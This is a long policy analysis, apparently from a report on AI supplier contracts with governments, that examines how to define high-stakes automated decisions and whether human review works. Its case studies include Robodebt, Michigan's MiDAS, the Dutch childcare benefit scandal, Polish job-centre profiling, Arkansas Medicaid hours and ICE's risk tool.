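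### What "social credit" would mean in a contract

"Social credit" is the only example OpenAI gives of its third red line. The phrase suggests a single score for every citizen. China has never had one nationwide, though many people believe it does. Much of its system consists of blacklists, such as one that stops people who ignore court judgments from buying plane tickets. An agency could argue that its own rating of a few thousand contractors is nothing like a universal score or China's blacklists.

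Since January 2026, a Texas law (Texas Legislature, 2025) has barred governmental entities from using AI that evaluates or classifies people by "social behavior or personal characteristics" with the intent to assign a social score that could lead to certain harms. Much as in the EU Act, these include worse treatment in an unrelated context and treatment out of proportion to the person's behaviour. An earlier Texas bill also copied the EU's condition that the evaluation take place "over a certain period of time". The enacted ban has no such condition, so it could cover a model that rates everyone in one night.

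The word "intent" could let the agency avoid the ban by saying that it meant to assess security risks, not to assign a social score. The ban also binds only Texas public bodies, and federal law could weaken it. When Governor Greg Abbott signed the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), he warned in a statement that Congress might yet stop states from enforcing AI rules, and told agencies to protect their federal funding if it did. A contract term would not depend on state enforcement.

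The base-pass scheme is a borderline case under either law. If the model rates employees on their attendance and past security violations, the data comes from the same context as the pass, but if it uses their social media posts, the data probably doesn't. Debts could be classed as either, since security officials have long treated them as a sign that someone might accept a bribe. A supplier that wants to stop the scheme should therefore forbid any rating of a person's general trustworthiness, loyalty or character, and keep "social credit" only as an example.

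### Four tests for "high-stakes"

A list of banned uses will always be short, because no agency would sign a long one. The rest of the contract needs a general definition of high stakes, and drafters have four main options:

- **Fields.** The contract lists areas such as benefits, detention, immigration, policing and the use of force.
- **Effects.** The contract covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person, as Article 22 does.
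- **Severity.** It covers decisions that are irreversible or threaten someone's subsistence or liberty.
- **Scale.** It covers small harms if they fall on very many people.

The table applies them to a $50 parking fine from a camera, the suspension of a disability benefit, the refusal of a tourist visa, and a recommendation to strike a building.

| | Fields | Effects | Severity | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
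| Parking fine | Only if "policing" includes parking | Yes, it creates a duty to pay | Not for most people | Yes, if cameras issue thousands |
| Benefit suspension | Yes | Yes | Yes, it threatens subsistence | Yes, at 300 a day |
| Visa refusal | Yes | Yes | Depends on the traveller | Depends on the number |
| Strike recommendation | Yes, if recommendations count | Yes, if recommendations count | Yes | Not for a single strike |

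Only the benefit suspension passes all four tests. A suspension isn't reversible just because the agency can pay the money back later, since a tenant evicted in the meantime won't get the flat back. The severity test should therefore cover what happens to the person before anyone corrects the mistake.

The parking fine shows that the effects test is too broad. Any fine changes someone's legal position, so "legal effects" covers it even if the driver earns $200,000 a year. Wrong fines can still matter a great deal in bulk. If cameras issue 400,000 fines a year and misread one number plate in a hundred, 4,000 people wrongly owe a total of $200,000, and many will pay because contesting the fine costs more than $50. Requiring an official to study every photograph would be excessive, because checking a random sample would find the fault. The contract should therefore deal with scale by requiring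 monitoring rather than prohibiting automation.

The tests give different results for visa refusals because the effect of a refusal varies between travellers. A tourist can go somewhere else or apply again, while someone who wants to visit a dying parent may have no second chance. The UK regulator's draft guidance gives the similar example of a frozen bank account, which may be significant for some people and not for others. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the regulator encourages organisations to protect everyone unless they can confidently tell the two groups apart. A visa office usually can't, because applicants may not have to state that they are visiting a dying parent.

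Digital Watch's *EU–US draft data pact allows automated decisions on travellers* describes a draft agreement that would let European travellers request human intervention where domestic law authorises automated decisions about them. That right would come too late for the traveller refused at the airport, who could ask for a human and still miss the funeral.

The definition should cover decisions with "effects on a person", not only decisions "about a person". The strike recommendation, for example, may be about a building, and the strike may kill people the system never evaluated. The contract also has to state that recommendations count as decisions, or the agency will say that the commander made the only decision.

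A workable definition would use the effects test and require the effects to be serious, so that an ordinary parking fine wouldn't count. It would also list fields in which every adverse decision counts as high-stakes, so that the agency couldn't avoid the ban by claiming that a particular claimant had savings.

### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government has graded automated decision systems by their stakes since 2019. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts systems into four levels, largely by how long the effects last and whether anyone can reverse them. The effects are often "reversible and brief" at Level I and "irreversible and perpetual" at Level IV. Systems at Levels I and II may decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, a person must intervene at specific points and make the final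 decision. A Level IV system also needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies the directive to systems that assist an officer, even if the officer makes the final decision. An agency therefore can't avoid the directive by having an officer click to approve each output. But that click might satisfy the directive's requirement that a human make the final decision. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft, proposed that people also review the output "for accuracy and appropriateness" at the top two impact levels. It would also have required departments to document human overrides. Canada amended the directive in June 2025.

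Departments determine their system's level by answering a questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and Level III starts at 51%, or about 86 points. The questions on the type of decision and its impact on people are worth at most 60 points together. A system could score the maximum on both and remain at Level II, where no person has to make the decision, unless it scored about 26 more points for things like sensitive data or an opaque algorithm. This may be rare, since many decisions with severe effects involve sensitive data, but a contract should not let a low score on data offset the loss of someone's income.

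The tool also takes 15% off a system's risk score if the department scores at least 80% on 41 questions about consultation, data quality and other safeguards. A system with 95 points would fall from 56% to 48%, and so from Level III to Level II. Even if the safeguards are real, a wrong decision would affect the claimant just as much. Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score, so ignorance about a risk can make the system look safer.

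Canada does publish the results, so outsiders can challenge an implausible score. A supplier could use the levels as a starting point, as long as the contract fixes the level for each adverse decision in advance and stops the agency from lowering it alone.

### A system that may grant but not refuse

Both outright bans and stakes tests are easier to accept if the system can still approve applications. Under a one-way rule, a program may grant a benefit, visa or permit by itself, but only a person may refuse one. Most applicants get a quick answer, and officials spend their time on people who might be refused.

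The EU's 1995 data protection directive contained a version of this rule. It allowed an automated decision connected with a contract if the person got what they had asked for, and otherwise required safeguards such as a chance to state their view. The GDPR dropped the distinction, but Germany's data protection act keeps it for insurers, who may decide a claim automatically if they grant it. California has applied the same logic to health insurance since 2025. Software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, which only licensed clinicians may judge. Canada's directive is one-way in a weaker sense, because it requires an individual explanation for any denial from Level II upwards.

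The rule also works outside benefits decisions. A model could recommend releasing a detainee but not holding one. It could take a building off a target list after detecting a school next door, but not add one.

The rule does not work where people compete for something scarce. The European Commission notes that giving some people preference means treating others less favourably, and mentions housing and employment programmes. If a model awards 900 of 1,000 training places by itself, only 100 are left for the applicants whose files an official reviews. The contract should limit the rule to benefits that everyone who qualifies can receive.

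Even then, officials may refuse claims too readily. If the model pays 9,000 claims and sends the other 1,000 to officials, they know that it approved none of the claims they review. The agency can weaken that signal by including a random share of the claims the model would have approved. Mistaken approvals can also create debts. A family wrongly paid $400 a month for a year may owe $4,800 when the agency notices, so the contract should treat recovering the money as an adverse decision that a person must make.

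German administrative law instead uses discretion as the test. Under section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may issue a fully automated decision only if legislation permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. A program may calculate a payment that a law sets at a fixed sum per child, but a person has to decide whether to waive a debt when the law says the authority "may" do so because of hardship. The parties can usually settle which kind of decision is involved by reading the statute before deployment.

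But a decision can be high-stakes even when the official has no discretion. If a law requires an agency to stop a benefit once income passes a limit, a wrong income figure can still leave the claimant unable to pay rent. Germany's rule for social benefits is looser, permitting full automation unless something about the case calls for an official, though the authority must consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automatic process would miss. Both rules cover only fully automated decisions, so an agency may be able to avoid them by adding a nominal reviewer. A supplier could keep the distinction based on discretion and avoid this weakness by prohibiting use of the system to recommend how an official should use discretion against someone.

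### Old lists and harmless uses

Lists of banned uses go out of date. A drafter in 2019 might have banned risk scores in benefits cases without thinking of a language model that summarises the file. Worse, a court may infer that the parties meant to allow whatever the list leaves out. Naming decisions instead of technologies helps, because "stopping a disability benefit" will mean the same thing after the software changes. The general definition of high stakes should also apply to everything the list omits. Canada's directive calls for a review every two years, and the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* records amendments in 2021, 2023 and 2025. A contract can copy that schedule, but an agency may refuse to add anything at the review, so the old list has to stay in force until both sides agree on a new one.

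Lists also ban uses that nobody objects to. A ban on AI "in benefit terminations" would stop an official from using a model to translate the termination letter into Somali or look for evidence in the claimant's favour. The AI Act handles such cases by exempting narrow procedural tasks. A contract can avoid most of them by banning specific functions within the field, such as scoring claimants or recommending that they lose their benefit.

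The ban would still cover some useful systems. A model that scores claimants might make fewer mistakes than officials do, in which case banning it would leave some people worse off. The supplier should therefore limit the list to uses where a reviewer has nothing to check the output against, such as ratings of character and predictions of individual wrongdoing. Whether benefit terminations belong on the list depends on how many mistakes officials catch when they can check the output against the claimant's file.

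## Is the missing human the cause of the harm? Robodebt and Michigan

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people who had received social security benefits. Under the scheme, which Australians call Robodebt, software found the supposed overpayments, sent the letters and calculated the debts. Michigan automated its search for unemployment fraud at about the same time. The state later reviewed findings that software had made alone and findings in which staff took part, so the two can be compared. In both places, having an official approve each decision could have prevented some of the harm, but much of it came from a bad rule that officials applied too.

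### How averaging creates a debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures cover longer periods. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) describes how Robodebt's software divided a person's taxed income evenly over the fortnights in the period, then compared the result with what the person had reported.

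Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of a year, A$26,000 in all. They then lose the job and spend the other 13 fortnights on a benefit, truthfully reporting no income. If the tax record shows only the yearly total, the software assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights. The person seems to have hidden A$13,000 while on the benefit. If a fortnightly income of A$1,000 reduces the benefit by A$500, the government demands A$6,500 that the person does not owe.

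Averaging works for someone who earns the same wage all year. But many people on benefits have casual or short-term jobs, as Justice Murphy pointed out in the 2021 judgment, so the government was using the method on the people it suited least.

### What officials did before Robodebt

Compliance officers used to review about 20,000 of these files a year by hand, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023), a blog that reprints part of the official inquiry's report. An officer who saw a mismatch could ask the employer for pay records. Under Robodebt, an automatic letter told the person to confirm or correct their income by a deadline. If they sent nothing, or too little, the software treated the average as correct. Some letters asked about jobs from years earlier, and many people struggled to find the payslips. The government took money from later benefits, tax refunds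 and bank accounts, and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 people.

Robodebt therefore removed the officer and also made the recipient responsible for the evidence. A government could do either without the other. If an officer had approved each debt from a list of names and averaged incomes, recipients would still have had to find the payslips. If the software had needed fortnightly pay records from the employer before it could raise a debt, it would have done far less harm, even with no officer involved.

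Removing the officer did make the scheme much faster. Information Age reports that the aim was to do in a week what the department had usually done in a year. At the old pace of 20,000 files a year, officers would have needed more than 21 years to reach 433,000 people. By 30 May 2017, a tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 cases. Officers working at the old pace would have reviewed only about 38,000 files by then. This supports the argument that even an official who never disagrees with the system limits the damage by working slowly.

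But averaging predated the automation, as BTW Media notes, and staff were more involved in the scheme's later phases. Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, lists the first phase as the "PAYG Manual Intervention Process". (Under PAYG, employers deduct tax from wages.) Officials who averaged incomes by hand would have produced the same false debts more slowly.

### What the courts and the Royal Commission found

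Deanna Amato, a former benefit recipient, challenged her debt in a test case. On 27 November 2019 the government agreed to court declarations that the debt was invalid because it was based on averaged tax data. A class action, *Prygodicz*, had begun eight days earlier. The government withdrew the debts, promised refunds and in 2021 settled the class action for a further A$112 million.

The declaration in the 2021 judgment covers debts for which the government "relied solely" on tax data and had no evidence that the person earned a constant income. As in Europe's ban on predicting crime, "solely" describes the evidence, and the declaration does not mention automation. A debt would have been just as invalid if an official had studied the file for an hour and then relied only on averaged tax data.

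Justice Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found much more. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) quotes its findings. In late 2014, lawyers inside the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, officials told two ministers that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that later went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change. In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) found that two of six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by intentionally misleading officials while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared.

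The new documents let recipients reopen the case. On 23 June 2026 Justice Beach set aside the 2021 settlement orders and approved a new settlement of up to A$548.5 million, on top of the earlier A$112 million. Up to A$475 million of the new settlement is compensation, and SBS News reports about 125,000 registered claimants. A person who repaid a debt based wholly on averaging can take A$1,750 without proving loss, or ask for an individual assessment. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if the debt materially contributed to that death. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, while the budget package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion.

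So competent people did examine the rule, and several told the government it was wrong. The lawyers could only advise, and a tribunal member could cancel one debt but not stop the software from raising the next. An official reviewing individual debts would probably have had less power than either, with instructions to apply the average and no authority to question it.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called "removing the human element" a "key factor in the harm", in a passage that the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) quotes. But its recommendations on automation called for a clear way to challenge decisions, plain explanations, published rules and a body to audit the systems. It did not recommend that an official approve every automated decision. Both positions can be right if the missing officials made the harm larger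 and harder to stop, while the false debts themselves came from averaging.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency ran a $47 million computer system called MiDAS, which decided fraud cases by itself from October 2013 to August 2015. It also averaged wages, because employers reported them by the quarter while benefits depended on weekly earnings. Suppose a claimant earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses the job and claims benefits for the other eight. Averaging gives $500 for each of the 13 weeks, so the claimant seems to have concealed wages in all eight benefit weeks.

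MiDAS went further than Robodebt because it accused people of fraud, which requires intent. It sent them a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer checked, and could treat a failure to reply as grounds for a fraud finding. The penalty could be four times the overpayment. FOX 17 (2016) reported that a state audit found the agency needed to explain its accusations better. According to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the notices were so poor that people missed the deadline to appeal. Of those who did appeal, only 8% had the fraud finding upheld. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that the system often lacked information it needed because of a fault in importing data.

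The 93% figure comes from the state's first review, in 2016. The state re-examined 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 (Michigan Building Trades, 2017). The rate applies to cases the software had decided alone (Associated Press, 2017). The agency reported lower rates when it finished reviewing all the cases that nobody had appealed (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

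| Who made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Reversals (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The fair comparison is therefore 85% with 44%, because the 93% figure covers only the first batch of automated cases, while the 44% figure covers all the cases that went to staff. If the 40,195 automated cases include that first batch, about 74% of the rest were reversed.

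The agency did not explain how it chose which cases to refer to investigators, so the fall from 85% to 44% does not show how much human review helped. If investigators received the most suspicious cases, more of those claimants would have committed fraud to begin with, and the investigators may have added little. If they received the most difficult cases, the fall understates how much they helped.

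The review also covered only people who ended up with a fraud penalty. It left out everyone an investigator had cleared, even though clearing innocent people is an investigator's job. To measure the investigators' effect, the state would have had to choose at random which cases went to investigators and count everyone they cleared.

A reversal did not always mean the claimant was owed the money. In most reversals, the person had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. The agency also reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Employers often failed to supply them, so some reversals show only that evidence was missing.

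Even so, 44% is a terrible rate for findings in which staff took part. An earlier count, in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gives the reasons for 6,872 of these reversals. In 72% of them (about 4,950), staff involvement had not prevented the original finding from relying on averaged quarterly wages, a practice the US Department of Labor later disallowed.

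In another 15%, about 1,030 cases, the reviewers contacted the claimant and learned something new. These cases are better evidence for human involvement than the overall comparison because they show what the reviewers did that the software had not. An official who only approved a list would not have learned the new information.

### What the claimants sued over

Two lawsuits over MiDAS argued that claimants had not received proper notice or a chance to respond. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, claimants complained that the state had taken their wages and tax refunds without first giving them a fair hearing. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 in 2022 that they could seek money from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process. The state then settled for $20 million.

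In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, claimants sued agency officials and companies that had worked on the system. In 2019, a federal appeals court allowed the due process claim against the officials to continue, without deciding whether anyone was liable. The claimants said the state owed them proper notice and a hearing before they lost their property. An official's silent approval would not have given them either.

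The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped letting software decide fraud cases in August 2015 and gave the job to trained staff. The agency (2017) also said, when it announced an agreement in another lawsuit, that it would continue to delay collection while an appeal was pending, which protects people even when staff decide a case wrongly.

### An official who answered only half the question

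Another unlawful Australian benefits system did involve an official. The Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, penalises job seekers who miss appointments or other compulsory tasks. After repeated failures, a person can lose their payment for four weeks and must then reapply. An official at Services Australia considered whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official recorded that the person had none, the software cancelled the payment automatically.

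Until April 2022 this matched the law, which said that the government "must" cancel in those circumstances. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so somebody had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate even when the person had no reasonable excuse. For example, a person might have missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon. The software carried on as before, and the officials never considered whether cancellation was appropriate. The Ombudsman found that the employment department's policy staff and its lawyers had each assumed the other team understood how the change would work.

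The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) counts 985 unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people, before the department paused cancellations in July 2024. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, but about 16% of people using the employment service. By December 2025, 604 people had received a total of A$872,963.80, an average of about A$1,445.

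A contract that bans only decisions made without a human might not cover these cancellations, because an official took part in every case. That official may have had enough time and information to judge the excuse properly, but nobody decided whether to cancel. A definition of meaningful human involvement should therefore require a person to make each judgment that the law leaves open, including the final one.

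Australian law treats a decision made by an authorised computer program as a decision of the department's secretary, the official who heads the department. An agency could use such a rule to argue that a human had decided, even if no one had seen the case. The contract should say that this kind of legal fiction does not count as human involvement.

People also made mistakes earlier in the process. Private employment services recorded many of the missed tasks that led to penalties, and the Ombudsman found that officials overturned a high proportion of these services' decisions. The employment services also gave Services Australia too little information to investigate properly, so even a careful official could be working from a poor record.

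A different fault affected far more people. From December 2020, the system used wrong dates to calculate the four weeks that people with suspended payments had to get back in touch before losing the payment, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks*. The system also failed to send notices as intended. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, reports more than 80,000 cancellations under this rule in the year before the department paused it, though not all of them were necessarily wrong. An official could have caught the fault by checking when the notice went out, but would probably have approved the cancellations after seeing only the system's date.

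The department corrected the dates and notices and resumed these cancellations on 26 October 2026. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return*, objects that people can still lose their payments without human oversight. Other cancellations, including those for persistent failures, remain paused. The department's secretary promises "enhanced human decision making" before they return in early 2027 (Duggan, in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*). In 2022, Parliament also required a set of digital protections for job seekers, but the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations still has only a draft.

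### Which causes a ban on automation would reach

A ban on automated decisions is most effective against the lack of any check before the government acts. It would have slowed Robodebt down and stopped MiDAS from issuing tens of thousands of fraud findings on its own. How much more it achieved would depend on whether the official could contact the claimant or employer, as the reviewers did in Michigan.

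Human review does much less to correct an unlawful rule. Officials normally have to follow their agency's instructions, and reviewing more files does not let them change those instructions. A supplier could instead require the agency to state the rule's legal basis before using the system, and to pause the system if tribunals repeatedly reject its results. The pause matters more because an agency may misstate the law, as Robodebt's Cabinet proposal shows.

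A ban on automation also does not by itself put the burden of proof back on the agency. An official can still approve the debt when no payslip arrives. The influence test would help if the contract also required evidence other than the system's output. Without the averaged income, the Robodebt file in the A$26,000 example contains only a yearly total and the person's truthful reports, which do not justify a debt. The contract should also state that a person's silence is not evidence against them.

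Robodebt's main calculation was simple division. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Royal Commission described the automation as a rigid system of business rules. An agency that accepted the strictest clause from an AI supplier could still run such a scheme on its own software. The supplier could prohibit the agency from using its model to write the averaging program or the demand letters, but a programmer could write both in an afternoon without the model.

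## Does an official's approval change the outcome? Six state systems

Some of Michigan's reviewers reversed a fraud finding after learning something new from the claimant. They were free to contact people and had the power to act on the answers. Officials also took part in six other state systems, but the agencies had arranged the work so that a different result was unlikely. Depending on the system, the officials lacked reasons, time, authority, a full set of options, a way to say no as easily as yes, or access to the file.

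### A high score and no explanation

About 583,000 Dutch households receive childcare benefit, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. From 2013 the tax authority used a "risk classification model" to find applications likely to contain mistakes. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains how the model worked. It checked each application for several dozen risk factors and added up the points. Its developers had compared past correct and incorrect applications, so an application that resembled the incorrect ones scored higher. Applicants with low scores got their money automatically, and an official reviewed the applications with the highest scores.

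The official could ask the parent for more evidence or label the parent a fraudster, but was not told why the score was high. Nationality could have raised it, because the model used "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" as a risk factor. A low income could also have raised it, according to NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* (2021).

Suppose a Turkish bus driver and a Dutch neighbour both forget to sign their contracts with the same day-care centre. The system pays the neighbour, whose score is low, but sends the driver's file to an official because the driver's score is high. The official finds the missing signature and concludes that the model was right. The mistake is real, but the official can't know that the neighbour made it too.

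A mistake like that could ruin a family, because a missing signature was enough for the tax authority to reclaim every past payment and stop all future ones. Poorer parents often owed the most, since the state had paid up to 96% of their childcare costs. Payments stopped as soon as the model selected an application, before any official looked at the file. The tax authority had to recover enough from suspected fraudsters to pay for its new detection methods, which gave it little reason to look for innocent explanations.

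The data protection authority found that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory, and it later fined the tax authority €2.75 million, according to Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher. A parliamentary committee called the injustice to parents unprecedented, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. By June, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. The data protection authority had set out to examine, among other things, whether the tax authority breached Article 22 of the GDPR. The violations listed in its summary all concern nationality data, so it could condemn the model without deciding whether the officials' review was real.

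Showing officials the reasons would have solved only part of the problem. An official who saw that a parent had received points for not being Dutch might have objected, but the rule about missing signatures would have been just as harsh. Officials also discriminated without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. Amnesty International therefore wants the government to explain decisions to the people affected, regardless of how much a human took part. A parent who knew about the nationality points could have challenged them even if the official never did.

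### Fewer than one change in a hundred

Clerks in Polish job centres met unemployed people face to face and could change the system's result, but they rarely did. From 2014 a scoring tool put each unemployed person into one of three profiles, which determined what help the person could apply for. Part of the score came from a computer-based interview with a fixed list of answers to each question. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, reports that the question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers, and that 2% of unemployed people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

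People in the third profile were less likely to get help. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, reports in *Poland* that single mothers, disabled people and people in the countryside were more likely to be placed in it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling shut many people out of employment programmes and deprived them of a right of appeal.

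About a third of unemployed people were in the third profile, and clerks reportedly changed well under 1% of all results.

The low rate did not mean that staff trusted the tool. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. But a busy clerk gained nothing by changing a profile, which took time and might have to be justified to a manager. Some clerks may also not have thought to question the profile. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, a study of the tool, observes that such administrative tools often escape attention because they look technical.

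These figures don't prove that the clerks ignored wrong results. A clerk may find profiling a waste of time without thinking that a particular person belongs in another group. The override rate may also understate the clerks' influence. A clerk who expected an answer to push someone into the third profile could encourage or enter a different answer, and the records would show no override.

Poland's Commissioner for Human Rights, in *The Commissioner's application to the Constitutional Tribunal*, objected that the law allowed the use of personal data without proper guarantees. The main complaint was a formal one, that an act of parliament should have listed the data the tool could use. In June 2018 the Tribunal ruled against the system on this ground in *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed*, and the government later decided to scrap it. Because the ruling did not depend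 on the clerks' role, Parliament could have put the list into a statute and kept a tool whose results clerks almost never changed.

Reviewers may have even less time when the decision is whether to kill someone. Laperruque cites accounts of hurried reviews of Lavender's targets, which unnamed Israeli intelligence officers gave to +972 Magazine in 2024. One officer said a check usually took about 20 seconds, enough to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Records of what the analysts opened before approving a target could settle the dispute, but outsiders have no access to them.

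### The nurse could not change the hours

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of home care to give disabled people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The state then began using an algorithm instead, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reports. The algorithm placed each person in a "resource utilization group" based on their diagnoses and answers to assessment questions, and the group determined their hours. Nurses still assessed people but could not alter the result.

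One of those people, a man named Ledgerwood, has cerebral palsy and needs almost constant care. He had been receiving 56 hours of care a week, but after an assessment in February 2016 the algorithm allowed him 32, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*. That 43% cut matches the average cut that he and other claimants alleged in a later lawsuit. A nurse could not have added hours, even after recording every task he needed help with.

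This kind of review is hard to recognise as nominal because the nurses did real work. They are trained to judge what care a person needs, and the assessment gave them the relevant information, but they had no authority to act on it. *ARChoices—Fighting the 4,000 Cuts*, by the claimants' lawyers at Legal Aid of Arkansas, reports that the nurses could not even warn people which answer would reduce their hours of care, because they did not know how the algorithm worked. Senior officials testified that they could not explain it either and knew of nobody at the department who could.

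The courts objected to the way the state had introduced and explained the algorithm:

- After a trial in October 2016, a federal judge found that the state had not given people an adequate written explanation of the cuts.
- In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the new system, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017).
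- In May 2018 a state judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the algorithm because the public had not received adequate notice of it. The case affected about 8,000 people, the Associated Press (2018) reported.

The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* shows that the 2018 order barred the method only until the department had properly adopted a rule for it. The department went to the legislature for an emergency rule and was soon using the algorithm again. Griffen held the department in contempt, but the state's Supreme Court overturned that finding in April 2019. A better notice would have told people about the algorithm in advance, but the nurse would still have had no say over the hours.

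Giving the nurses their discretion back might not have restored all the care. The older programmes had allowed up to 48 or 56 hours a week, while the new one limited most people to fewer than 40, and the state could also have capped the hours nurses awarded if it wanted to spend less. A formula can also be justified, because two nurses may award different hours to people with the same needs. But the state could have let nurses depart from the formula's number if they recorded a reason in the assessment. That would have kept some consistency while letting nurses adjust the hours for people whose needs the questions missed.

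### A tool that could no longer recommend release

When US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests someone, an officer decides whether to hold them until an immigration judge hears the case. Since 2012, a program called the Risk Classification Assessment has recommended whether to detain or release each person. Evans and Koulish (2020) were the first to make the program's method public, in *Manipulating Risk*.

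Under President Obama, the program stopped recommending that people get the chance of release on bond. In June 2017, the Trump administration removed the program's ability to recommend release, even for people with the lowest risk. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* explains that these changes left detention without bond as the program's only substantive recommendation.

Suppose an officer always follows the program, and 40 of the 100 people arrested in a month are low-risk. If the program recommends releasing those 40, the officer releases them. Once the program can no longer recommend release, the same officer, still following it, detains all 100. An officer who wants to release someone now has to do so without the program's support.

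The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) and a public defenders' office sued over this in 2020, in *Velesaca v. Decker*. ICE's New York office had nearly stopped granting release or bond to people awaiting hearings, according to NYCLU's *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*. Before June 2017, the office released about 47% of the people it considered low-risk, and afterwards about 3%. A federal judge issued a preliminary injunction requiring ICE to consider each person individually.

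The injunction did not change the program. That December, the claimants' lawyers told the court that ICE was still using the modified version. In NYCLU (2020), their motion to enforce the order, they wrote that ICE's witness could not name any substantive policy or practice the agency had changed to comply. This is one side's account, but the claim about the program is specific and would have been easy to disprove.

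The program's own contribution is harder to determine. The New York office may have decided to detain nearly everyone and treated the program's recommendation as a formality. If so, restoring the release option would not have freed many people. The office later returned to near-total detention. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025) summarises a filing in which lawyers said that the office released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025, a detention rate of 99.8%. Those figures imply about 500 arrests, and an office that releases only one person in 500 probably has a policy of detention regardless of what its software recommends.

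The program could recommend holding people but not releasing them, the reverse of a one-way rule. Letting officials depart from a recommendation would not have prevented this, so the contract should also prohibit the agency from removing the favourable options.

### Explaining only the rejections

The UK Home Office has a less drastic way of favouring one answer. Its Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool searches immigration records and recommends what officials might do next in a case. Officials reportedly have to explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one.

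Suppose accepting a recommendation takes five seconds and writing an explanation takes three minutes. An official who doubts 20 of the day's recommendations can spend an hour explaining those doubts or accept all 20 in less than two minutes. Most people would write explanations for the worst cases and accept the marginal ones.

In evidence that the Information Commissioner's Office reproduces, the Home Office said that the tool could let staff spend more time on casework instead of searching for the next suitable action. If officials use that time to study each case, the recommendation may do little harm. It is also sensible for the Home Office to ask officials to explain rejections, because the answers can show its programmers where the rules go wrong. But it could learn the same thing, and also find careless approvals, by asking for reasons in a random sample of all cases.

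The evidence that IPIC makes review nominal is weaker than the evidence about the other systems. The rule about explanations makes deference more likely, but nobody can tell how much without figures for how often officials reject recommendations and how often they should have. In a freedom of information case, the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (2024), ruled that the Home Office could keep some details of the tool secret to protect the operation of immigration controls. The regulator was not asked whether officials' review was meaningful.

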